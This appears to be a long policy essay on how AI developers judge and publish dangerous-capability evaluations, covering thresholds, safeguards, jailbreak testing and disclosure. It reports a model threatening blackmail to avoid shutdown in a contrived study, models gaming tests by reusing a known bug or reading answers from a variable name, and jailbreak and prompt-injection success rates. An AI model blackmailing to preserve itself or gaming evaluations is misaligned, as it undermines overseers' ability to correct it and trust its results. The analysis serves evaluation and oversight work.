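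Readers can check these comparisons but have little way to check the limits. OpenAI set three of the limits with help from a survey of 14 outside experts and acknowledges that this was difficult. It doesn't explain why 0.60 would be dangerous and 0.55 would not, or how many limits a model would have to cross. All four tests concern biological design, so they rule out the Critical level only if an expert would need the model's help with design, rather than with ideas or laboratory work.

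In a test of AI research ability, Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs, most of which had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI says this is below its limit for High, but still doesn't give the limit in its written explanation.

### No stronger than an accepted model

A developer can make the case that a new model is safe by comparing it with an earlier one, without deciding how much ability is too much. The Frontier Model Forum describes two versions of this argument. The developer can argue that the new model is weaker than one that was safe without safeguards, or that it is about as strong as one that specific safeguards made safe and will have the same safeguards.

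Showing that a new model is less capable than another model is evidence of safety only if the other model was judged safe. AI Lab Watch points out that Anthropic repeatedly described Claude Sonnet 4 as less capable than Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic thought Opus 4 might itself be dangerous, so a weaker model could be dangerous too. Anthropic made a sounder version of the argument in June 2026, when it placed Claude Sonnet 5 below its threshold for automating AI research. Sonnet 5 had done worse on every automated test than Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already placed below that threshold.

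When developers base their judgement of a new model on an earlier one, they carry over any doubts about the earlier model and any mistakes in judging it, including weak elicitation or a badly placed limit. In 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of security measures and filters, because it had been unable to rule out that the model gave dangerous help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* explains that the next model, Opus 4.1, needed no new tests under the company's policy. The policy required them if a model was notably more capable, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of better elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic ran some automated tests anyway. Without them, its only evidence about the danger of Opus 4.1 would have been the inconclusive results from Opus 4.

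Rules like this are safe only if the developer compares each new model with the last one it fully tested. If it compares each model with the previous release instead, three threefold increases in effective compute amount to a 27-fold increase without triggering new tests.

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is a harder case. Anthropic concluded that it was below CB-2, the threshold for new chemical or biological weapons, because it was weaker in this area than Mythos 5. Yet Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some. In one test, models had to analyse RNA sequences and design new ones, and Opus 5's average score was better than the scores of about three quarters of 57 human specialists. In another, Opus 5, using only its own reasoning, beat a specialised protein model at predicting which virus shells would assemble.

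Anthropic calls both tests necessary but insufficient indicators of the ability to design new biological sequences. A model that failed them would probably lack that ability, but the tests can't help rule it out in a model that passes. Anthropic therefore needed other evidence that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5.

That evidence came partly from a small experiment. Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 ran twice, at different effort settings. It produced 17 unranked designs in one run and none in the other, where it did nothing visible for the last eight hours. Anthropic attributes both failures to the model's tendency to check its own work endlessly.

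One success and two failures are very weak evidence of a difference in ability. If the success had been equally likely to come from any of the three runs, it had a one in three chance of coming from Mythos 5. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, objects that no sensible user would let a model idle for eight hours without stepping in, and that the effort settings may have been too high. The first objection is especially strong for CB-2, because the threshold assumes a well-resourced team using the model as a specialist, and such a team would notice that the model had stopped working.

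Anthropic ran no uplift trials or expert probing on Opus 5, reasoning that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5, but such trials could have tested that assumption. Mythos 5 was also an uncertain reference point. In June, Anthropic had called its decision to place Mythos 5 below CB-2 much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A reader who doubts that decision loses one of the main reasons to accept the verdict on Opus 5. In September, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Opus 5.5 by comparing it with Mythos 5.1.

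### Safeguards as a precaution

A developer that can't rule out danger can act as if the model were dangerous. OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer. It treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry and applied the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice enough to meet the High threshold.

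A precaution can give a developer time to find out more, as OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of test results. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, began monitoring all use of the model as an agent and planned tests with government agencies.

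OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI had decided by 1 September that Astra met this definition. OpenAI's experts had given Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack, and supervised it without offering any ideas. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

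Even this positive finding required judgement. The definition refers to many systems, but OpenAI's experts describe only two. When Irregular tested Astra separately, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges but never succeeded against a fully protected target. Arguably, OpenAI had not shown that Astra met the definition, but it did not need proof because it had already decided to treat the model as if it might be Critical.

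### Why a low score has to prove more

A threshold argument needs much stronger evidence than a precautionary one because a mistake can do more harm. A developer that adds unnecessary safeguards loses time and frustrates legitimate users, but one that wrongly decides a model is harmless may release a dangerous model without safeguards.

Let *P* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm it would then do without safeguards, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards prevent all the harm, they are worth having when *P* × *H* is greater than *C*, which is the same as

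*P* > *C*/*H*

If the harm from a dangerous model would be 100 times the cost of safeguards, a developer should add them whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1%. A high score on one doubtful test may be enough to justify the safeguards, because the developer only has to show that the chance could plausibly be that high. To justify releasing the model without them, the developer has to show that the chance is below 1%.

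A model's failure on a single test will rarely show that the chance of danger is below 1%. If the chance was 30% before the test, a failure brings it below 1% only if the test misses a real ability less than about 2.4% of the time. To establish that miss rate with 95% confidence, evaluators would have to run the test about 125 times on models known to have the ability, with no misses.

Safeguards are rarely perfect, so the break-even point is usually higher. If they prevent only half the harm, the break-even point rises from 1% to 2%. Safeguards can also hinder useful work. Under its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is real. With the special access that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and expected the new safeguards to interrupt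 some work unrelated to cybersecurity.

Developers can more easily treat a model as dangerous when the safeguards already exist. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both did this with their strongest models for known biological threats, against which they already had protections. For new biological threats, which would have required stronger protections, both argued that their models fell short of the threshold. The models may well be further from that threshold, but the developers also had more to lose by conceding that a model had reached it, so those arguments deserve closer scrutiny. A developer will sometimes accept a burdensome precaution at the highest level too, as OpenAI did when it decided to pause work on Astra.

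### Dangerous but contained

Anthropic relies on containment for CB-1, its threshold for known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether any model crosses this threshold. It treats Opus 5 as if it does, because Opus 5 is broadly more capable than Sonnet 4.6 and other models it had already treated this way. The test results also support this decision. Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 on two long virology tasks where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the virologists' average.

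Anthropic then argues that its protections keep the risk low, though not negligible. These protections include classifiers, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards, so the danger depends on the version as well as the model.

A containment argument requires proof that the safeguards work, but not that the model is harmless. Like capability tests, safeguard tests can leave the answer uncertain. Testers who break a safeguard show that it can fail, but if they don't break it, a more skilled or more patient attacker still might.

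In April 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works on many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own tests confirmed this. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) reports that AISI could not verify the final version. The article says the new safeguards may be strong, but that the public has only OpenAI's word for it. GPT-5.5 was about as capable at cyberattacks as Mythos, which Anthropic had not released to the public, so the decision to release GPT-5.5 depended heavily on those safeguards.

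A high average refusal rate is not enough either. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. The other layers of protection would then have to stop the attack. For biology, OpenAI argues that a single failure to refuse matters less, because an attacker would probably need tailored help with many separate steps. That is plausible for a novice, but someone stuck on a single problem may need only one good answer.

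Once the safeguards are in place, Anthropic considers it less important to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold, and may discuss it in less detail. This saves effort on tests that would not change the release decision. But the model's ability still matters if someone steals the weights or if Anthropic loosens the safeguards for trusted customers. It also matters if Anthropic later bases an argument about another model on a comparison with this one.

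### Expert judgement and fixed limits

Developers mostly prefer to let experts weigh the results, though they could avoid many of these disputes by publishing score limits and following them automatically. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic's safety policy has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk assessments since February 2026.

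The Frontier Model Forum gives several reasons for relying on judgement. Benchmarks are often only indirectly connected to real harm, and a model may gain a new kind of ability that existing tests don't measure. There is also no agreed method for turning the result of even a realistic attack simulation into an estimate of risk. The Forum adds that developers may choose to investigate more models than necessary, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an extra test.

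Two of Astra's results show how a fixed limit could mislead in either direction. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspects this score overstates Astra's ability. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used a different one that it recalled and that was already public. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

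On a protein-binding test with a limit of 30%, Astra scored zero, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Each task had five candidates, only one of which was a true binder, but the model didn't know how many true binders there were. If naming only the true binder counted as a correct answer, picking one candidate at random would score 20% on average. Astra's zero may therefore reflect how it understood the question more than its ability in biology. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because some earlier versions of Astra had worked out the number of true binders from a variable name.

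Critics reply that when experts weigh everything together, readers can't tell what result would have changed the decision. AI Lab Watch asks developers to publish their results, explain how they interpret them and say what would change their minds, and thinks this should be easy. The Opus 5 case supports the critics' complaint, because the model passed most of the marks that Anthropic had set for notable ability and Anthropic still placed it below CB-2. *Parv Mahajan's Shortform* agrees with Anthropic's overall conclusions about Opus 5 but finds serious problems of rigour in the company's reasoning about chemical and biological risks.

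Readers also need to know when a developer changes the standard itself. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons once covered significant help to attackers in general. By the time of Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it covered only models that could replace world-leading specialists. A model could fall below the new threshold while giving help that would have counted under the old one. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz calls the new threshold strictly harder to reach and notes that Anthropic described the change as a revision in its policy but as a clarification in the system card.

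Earlier in the year, Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6, but that its process was breaking down and might not lead to the right decision on Opus 5. A good decision about one model is weak evidence that the same process will work for the next, especially if the first model was well below the threshold.

Developers can use expert judgement and still commit to a plan in advance. Before the protein-design experiment, for example, Anthropic could have published how many runs it would make, how much human help each model would get, and how many successes would lead it to order an uplift trial. Experts could still have overruled the plan if a run was faulty, as long as they explained why. Readers would then have known which results Anthropic expected and which ones it had to explain afterwards.

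## The argument for publishing uncertain results

A developer whose tests can't settle whether a model is dangerous still has to decide whether to publish them. In 2023, Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, argued that sharing information about what language models can and can't do significantly reduces risk, even if it also attracts investment in AI. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch made a more practical case in 2024. He wanted developers to publish their dangerous-capability tests, methods and results so that outsiders could check the tests and hold companies to their conclusions. Neither of them set out the argument in steps, but together their reasons amount to roughly this:

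1. A weak test still carries information, above all about trends when the test conditions stay the same.
2. Without the results, outsiders would judge a model on less.
3. Outsiders can find errors only if they can see the methods.
4. A developer that publishes a result has to answer for its interpretation.
5. Misread results do less harm than silence.
6. Therefore developers should publish their results even when the conclusions are uncertain.

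The argument could hold without some of these premises. For example, the results might still help people prepare even if nobody ever found an error in a published test. But the argument depends on the claim about misreading, because a result that misleads people badly enough is worse than no result.

### What a weak test is worth

Suppose a government can prepare for a dangerous model, perhaps by stocking medicines or helping companies fix vulnerable software. Preparing costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10 if the model turns out to be dangerous, so preparing is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 10%. Before seeing any test results, the government puts that chance at 8%, so it doesn't prepare, and its expected loss is 0.08 × 10, or 0.80.

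A developer then publishes the result of a rather poor test, which is positive for 60% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. Of 1,000 models like this one, 80 would be dangerous and 920 harmless. The test would be positive for 48 of the dangerous models and 184 of the harmless ones. A positive result therefore raises the chance of danger to 21% (48 out of 232), which is enough to justify preparing. A negative result lowers it to 4% (32 out of 768). If the government prepares only after a positive result, its expected cost is:

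0.232 × 1 + 0.032 × 10 = 0.55

The test misses two in five dangerous models, and about four in five of its alarms are false. Acting on its results still reduces the expected loss by 0.25, about a third of the reduction a perfect test would give.

A result is only useful here if it changes a decision. If the government had started at 2%, a positive result would have raised its estimate to about 6%, and the government would have done nothing whatever the result. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, raised a more general form of this objection in 2023 when he answered Cotra's *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*. He doubted that anyone had a workable plan for responding if a model turned out to have dangerous capabilities. Developers have sometimes reacted since then. OpenAI, for example, paused work on GPT-6 Astra after a few days of test results. There is less evidence that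 governments or companies outside the industry change their plans because of a system card.

Weak tests are more useful for tracking trends than for measuring absolute capability, because a consistent error partly cancels out when scores are compared. If a poor scaffold halves every model's success rate, readers can still see how fast the scores are rising.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 gives outsiders a trend of this kind. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for the company's researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Few outsiders could say what 62.8% means for research at Anthropic, but if the conditions were the same, Model 2 is probably better at this work than the other two. The drop from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 suggests that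 differences of a few points may be noise.

Keeping test conditions the same doesn't guarantee that the error stays the same. A fixed token budget holds back newer models more than older ones, so a published trend can understate progress. It can overstate progress if developers train on the test questions. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs the same benchmarks on new releases for its public record of safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and keeps the questions private to stop developers from training on them. Developers can also rerun an older model whenever they improve their test set-up, so that readers can tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a better set-up.

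### What outsiders would judge on otherwise

In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* points out that until those results came out, it was unclear whether Google had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. Both companies had promised the White House to publish reports on significant new models, though some people argued that the promise didn't require a report on the day of release.

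Much of the industry usually releases models without publishing safety results. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and nine of those results were available by launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models. The developers may have run tests privately, and a count that goes back to 2021 probably includes many models too weak to worry about. But SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. It gave no comparable count for American companies.

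*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on what they disclose, found that only four of 13 companies tested for risks before release and reported the results at release: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. Companies disclosed more about their models' capabilities, which helps sales, than about risks, which could be used in lawsuits against them.

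If developers don't publish their tests for danger, people will judge how dangerous a model is from ordinary benchmarks, their own experience with the product, reports of incidents and whatever they already believed. A developer's uncertain biology test may be poor evidence of danger, but a score on general science questions is usually worse.

Most public data on model safety still comes from the developers' own testing, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Outsiders can test many models too, which weakens the case for relying on developers, and Gray Swan had published reports on 78 models by December 2026. But outsiders can't test Model 2 at all, and they usually get other models after release and with safeguards on, so they learn more about how well a model refuses than about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals.

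Christiano's argument suggests why it isn't enough for a developer to brief governments and auditors privately. People who work with language models every day already have a good intuitive sense of them, so published measurements mostly inform everyone else, and policy depends on what everyone else understands. Transformer adds that biosecurity experts and officials need to hear immediately if a model can explain new routes to a biological weapon. A confidential briefing could reach some of them, but not the hospital managers and software maintainers who would also have to prepare.

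### Finding the errors

According to Stein-Perlman, when a developer publishes its tests and explains its methods, outsiders can judge whether the tests are good, suggest improvements and adopt the tests for other models. With enough detail, they can also run the tests themselves and compare scores. For experiments with human participants, he wants the method described well enough for someone else to repeat the study.

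Because OpenAI published its analysis of an early trial of GPT-4 and biological weapons, a reader could challenge its conclusion. The trial compared people who had GPT-4 with people who didn't on five parts of the problem: thinking of a threat, obtaining materials, growing the agent, preparing it and releasing it. OpenAI reported no statistically significant effect, although experts with GPT-4 had done better on all five parts and students on three. It had treated the parts as five unrelated tests and made the significance threshold five times stricter for each. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), Chan argues that they were parts of one task and that combining them gives a significant effect.

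This choice can determine whether a result is significant. Suppose people with the model score 1.2 standard errors higher than people without it on each of five parts. None of those differences is significant alone, since the usual threshold is about two standard errors. If the parts are independent, the total is 2.7 standard errors higher, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But the same people usually do every part, and those who do well on one tend to do well on the others. With a correlation of 0.3 between parts, the total is only 1.8 standard errors higher, which is not significant. Chan's method is better suited to OpenAI's question, but a test of planning can't establish his conclusion that GPT-4 makes it easier for experts to develop bioweapons. Readers could have this argument only because OpenAI had published how it did the analysis.

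Published reasoning can be wrong even when the data are sound. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated AI research. It found no fault with how Anthropic presented its evidence, but objected that the argument left out the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR wrote one review of the report as it stood on 27 April and another that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

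Outsiders can sometimes find an error without seeing the methods, so the premise is too strong if it rules this out. When researchers reran Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, they got a much higher score, which showed that the first one was too low. But outsiders can't explain a disagreement between scores without the methods. Nobody outside Anthropic knows exactly why its score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was so much lower than METR's. To explain such a disagreement, outsiders may also need the records of individual runs. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers share full transcripts with outside evaluators, partly so that the evaluators can catch incorrect methods and misleading results.

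Publishing methods also helps only if someone checks them. Stein-Perlman wrote his 2024 recommendations partly out of annoyance that developers kept publishing test reports and nobody assessed whether the tests were good. A year later he did much of that work himself. A field's quality control is fragile if it depends on one critic, but he couldn't have assessed unpublished tests.

### Holding a developer to its interpretation

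Publishing results also makes a developer accountable for how it interprets them and how it responds, Stein-Perlman argues. Anthropic called one biology test saturated, then cited a below-threshold score on the same test for its next model. Readers could notice this by comparing the two system cards. If the first card had not been published, Anthropic could have changed its position without outsiders, and perhaps some of its own staff, knowing.

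This kind of accountability is weak, because no one can force a developer to explain an inconsistency, and a developer can word its conclusions vaguely enough to fit almost any later result. AI Lab Watch asks developers to publish what score would have changed their decision, which makes such vagueness harder. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Longpre et al., 2026) suggests publishing the developer's planned response to each problem that an outside assessment finds. These plans are easier to check when they are specific, such as repeating a faulty test by March rather than taking the fault seriously.

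Criticism can also discourage companies from publishing. Critics can examine only what a company publishes, so the companies that publish most get the most detailed criticism. AI Lab Watch's complaints about elicitation and missing thresholds are mainly about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, although Stein-Perlman had earlier ranked those three well ahead of the rest of the industry on their evaluations. A developer that publishes nothing faces at most one general complaint about secrecy. If journalists and customers treat a candid report as worse news than no report, they give every company a reason to publish less. They could reduce that incentive by asking companies that publish nothing for their results before attacking the flaws in published ones.

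### False reassurance

A negative result is most harmful when it leads people to drop a precaution they would otherwise have taken. Suppose the government in the earlier example had initially put the chance of danger at 15% instead of 8%. It would have prepared without any test, at a cost of 1. After a negative result from a test that detects 60% of dangerous models, the chance falls to 8%, and the government stops preparing. If the test works as described, this policy lowers the expected cost from 1.00 to 0.86.

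But suppose poor elicitation means that the test really detects only 20% of dangerous models. It also flags 20% of harmless ones, so its results provide no information. After a negative result, the chance that the model is dangerous is still 15%, but the government believes it is 8% and stops preparing.

| Chance of danger before the test | Dangerous models detected | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost if the government follows the test |
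|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 60% | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 8% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 15% | 60% | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 15% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.40 |

The useless test does little harm when the government wasn't going to prepare, because the only loss is some pointless preparation, but it does ten times as much harm when the government would have prepared. So misreading a result doesn't always do less harm than publishing nothing. It depends on what people would have done without the result, and the danger is greatest when a reassuring result concerns a model that many people already had reason to worry about.

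Developers should therefore publish a test's likely miss rate with its result. In this example, the government should stop preparing after a negative result only if the test misses fewer than about half of dangerous models. The developer doesn't have to know the rate exactly. Suppose it says the test might detect 60% of dangerous models or only 20%, and the government considers the two equally likely. A negative result then leaves a 12% chance that the model is dangerous. That is high enough for the government to keep preparing, so publishing the range prevents it from stopping by mistake.

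Developers seldom publish such a number, and small faults can add up to a large miss rate even when each step of the set-up looks reasonable. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine choices about how to test a model. If each choice preserves 95% of what the model can do and the effects multiply, the test captures 63% of the model's capability. At 90% per choice, it captures 39%. These percentages are hypothetical rather than measured.

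If a developer can't give a number, an outside reviewer can at least give an opinion, as METR did when it questioned how much misbehaviour Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 would catch. A policymaker can't use that opinion in a calculation, but it is a good reason not to treat the assessment as proof that the model doesn't misbehave.

Anthropic itself has warned against trusting safety scores too much. In a November 2026 research post, quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". It recommended that developers report statistical uncertainty and record how they configured each test. Both steps would help, but readers still wouldn't know the miss rate.

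Longpre and colleagues consider the option of announcing only that an independent review took place. This may be the most misleading kind of publication as well as the least informative. It gives outsiders some assurance but doesn't tell them what the reviewers found or whether the developer fixed any problems. Some will take the announcement as proof that the developer's practices are adequate. A critic can assess even a badly designed test if the developer describes it.

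Reassuring results also go out of date. METR's review of the automated-research argument applies to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and it excludes Mythos Preview. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered events up to 15 July, a delay that Mowshowitz thinks would have been fine a year earlier but now seems long. A date and a list of the models covered are easy to include, and they prevent readers from applying an old conclusion to a new model.

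### Alarm and marketing

In May 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. News outlets ran headlines saying that AI resorts to blackmail, and somebody mentioned the finding in Congress. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* explains that most of the coverage did not stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said that they had closed off the model's other options one by one until the harmful one looked best.

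This was a test of propensity under pressure, but people can misread capability results in the same way, turning a report that a model can do something under special conditions into a story that it does so routinely. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that such studies were effectively designed to grab headlines. Evan Hubinger, one of the Anthropic researchers, replied that they had prominently described the artificial conditions in everything they said about the study.

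Both of them have a point. Lynch said he wanted a shocking demonstration, so the researchers had reason to expect that people would be shocked. But they also published their methods. In July 2025, AISI criticised research of this kind for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and exaggerating its conclusions, though it acknowledged that not every study had these faults. Critics could make that case in detail because they had the methods. If Anthropic had kept the study private and an employee had leaked the threatening message, the headlines would probably have been just as bad and much harder to correct.

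In the decision example, a false alarm is a fairly small loss, 1 compared with 10 for a missed danger. False alarms may do more harm later, if people stop listening. Suppose that after several false alarms the government prepares after only half of the positive results. At a prior chance of 8%, its expected loss rises from 0.55 to 0.68, and if it ignores the alarms, the expected loss goes back to 0.80. Sacks's reaction suggests that this risk is real, since he used one misreported experiment to cast doubt on evaluations much more widely. A developer can reduce the risk by stating how often it expects such alarms to be false.

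Some critics also suspect developers of exaggerating danger to advertise how powerful their models are. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview turned Firefox bugs into working attacks 72% of the time. The test used a copy of the browser without some of its important defences, and the model nearly always relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed. With those bugs removed, the model fully succeeded in only 4.4% of attempts. Quoting the 72% without the 4.4% makes the model sound far more dangerous than the test showed.

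The lower number came from Anthropic too. A company interested only in publicity would be unlikely to have run the second version of the test, and admitting that its product may be dangerous gives regulators and people who want to sue it evidence to use against it. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which motive is stronger, but readers don't really need to know as long as they have the conditions under which a model got each score.

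Chan gives a milder example from ordinary benchmarks. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it reported that the model scored 88.7% on a well-known test of general knowledge, ahead of its competitors. But GPT-4o had reasoned step by step before answering, and the other models had not. Tested the same way as the others, it scored 87.2%. OpenAI's caption mentioned GPT-4o's step-by-step method but not that the other models hadn't used it. Chan advises readers to believe the specific claim and distrust the headline, which they can do only if the developer has published something specific.

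### Faster competition

Christiano took the objection about competition most seriously. Publishing what models can do might persuade investors to spend more on AI, and better measurements might help researchers make models more capable. Competitors could also learn which lines of research are working. For instance, they can see from Anthropic's score for Model 2 that a stronger model exists, even though they can't use it.

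He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harms. He thought a realistic improvement in public understanding could reduce the risk from AI by tens of percent. Developers who underestimate their models will spend too little on security, and even careful ones may wrongly assume, for example, that a model can't tell a test from real use. The people pushing AI forward fastest were already convinced that models are capable, and they were short of chips and trained researchers, so telling them again would add little.

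Christiano also argued that some of the acceleration pays itself back. If easy improvements come sooner, fewer of them are left for later. He guessed that speeding up progress by one day through better AI agents would slow it by about half a day later on. A day's delay later, when models are powerful and people are taking the danger seriously, might be worth twice as much as a day now. On these figures the gain and the loss cancel out:

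−1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0

He thought the repayment could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days. With the value of later time unchanged, the result could be anywhere from a loss of 1 to a gain of 0.8, so the calculation doesn't settle whether acceleration is good or bad, but it suggests that the loss is smaller than it first looks.

One of Christiano's reasons assumed that companies were investing little in AI agents, which left many easy improvements to use up. That is no longer true, so slower progress later probably offsets less of any acceleration now. His other reason has grown stronger, because developers that already sell agents to many customers don't need a safety report to learn that agents work. In either case, I expect one more published score to speed up progress only slightly, but a detailed account of how evaluators got the score could speed it up more.

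In 2023, when Cotra worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, she faced the closely related question of whether to fund research measuring what language models could do. She wanted to, but worried about acting on a view that most of her peers rejected, so she surveyed 47 experienced people working on risks from AI. Of the 30 who replied, 11 thought funding the research would be positive, 14 leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour.

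The survey is better evidence that the plan wasn't reckless than that it was right. Cotra chose the recipients and told them she wanted to go ahead. She worked for an important funder in their field, and she knew who gave each answer. She also disclosed that she was married to Christiano. And 11 of the 30 said their first instinct was to feel torn. Jonathan Uesato, one of the respondents, was more confident about dangerous-capability tests than general measurements, because the tests are more clearly about safety and less useful for improving models.

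Publication can encourage a different kind of race, in which companies compete for the highest score on a test of danger. The Alignment Research Center's team avoided ranking models in its 2023 report by giving only the number of AI agents that completed each task. But readers of such a report can't follow any one developer's progress, and trends are among the most useful things a weak test provides. Competition is healthier on tests where a lower score is better. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. On the tracker's measure of cheating, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%, so Google has an obvious score to lower.

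### Selective publication

A developer that publishes only its convenient results can mislead readers without saying anything false. Convenient results include high programming scores, which impress customers, and low hacking scores, which support the claim that a model is safe to release. Chan notes that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had reported for Claude 3, and suspects that GPT-4o did worse on the others.

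The decision example shows how selective publication makes a negative result weaker evidence that a model is harmless. Suppose a developer runs three tests with different set-ups, each as accurate as the original and independent of the others, and publishes one negative result if it gets any. At least one of the three will be negative for 78% of dangerous models and 99% of harmless ones. A government that initially puts the chance of danger at 15% and doesn't know about the other attempts will lower its estimate to 8%. The correct estimate is 12%, which is high enough that the government should have kept preparing.

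If readers knew that the developer had run all three tests and would publish any negative result, they could infer from its silence that all three were positive, and the chance of danger would be 83%. In practice, readers usually can't tell a company that hid a bad result from one that never ran the test. SemiAnalysis could not tell which explanation applied to each of the 813 releases it counted without published results.

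*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also discusses "safetywashing", in which a company creates the appearance of safety by reporting measures that do little to improve it. The paper proposes a detailed disclosure template for developers, and says that selective disclosure is harder to sustain when a model's card has to agree with its licence and acceptable-use rules. That would catch some contradictions but wouldn't reveal a test that the developer left out of all three documents, which is why the paper also recommends outside audits.

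If a developer published its list of tests before running them, hidden results would be much easier to detect, because readers could ask about any test missing from the system card. The developer would still need to add tests if a model showed an unexpected ability, but it could mark them as additions. Charnock and colleagues propose that, even at the lowest level of disclosure, developers tell outside evaluators about internal test runs, including those with conflicting results. An evaluator who knows that two runs succeeded and one failed can prevent the developer from reporting only the failure.

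Developers don't decide which of Gray Swan's results are published. Gray Swan writes its own benchmarks, runs them on new releases, and says that it publishes every result and pays for the work itself. It still has a conflict of interest, because it is releasing 12 new benchmarks that it developed with Nvidia, whose models it tests. Even so, the worst result in its tracker is for an Nvidia model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Attackers who hid instructions in the material that the model was processing succeeded 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts. But Gray Swan's public benchmarks mostly measure safeguards and behaviour, so readers still depend largely on what developers choose to publish about the underlying dangerous capabilities.

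## How much detail to publish, and what redaction costs the reader

Suppose a developer reports in a system card that its model scored 45% on a biology test, and concludes that the model is not dangerous. A reader can't judge that conclusion without knowing whether experts score 20% or 90%, whether the model refused half the questions, and what score would have worried the developer. But publishing everything about the test may help an attacker, spoil the test for later models or give away commercial secrets.

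### What a reader needs to know

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting question-based tests of chemical and biological abilities. They developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard assesses how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is, so a bad test could still meet it, but readers would have a chance of noticing the test's flaws.

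| Part of the report | What STREAM asks for | What a reader can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The danger the test relates to, the results that would count for or against it, and a sample question with a response | Whether the test matters |
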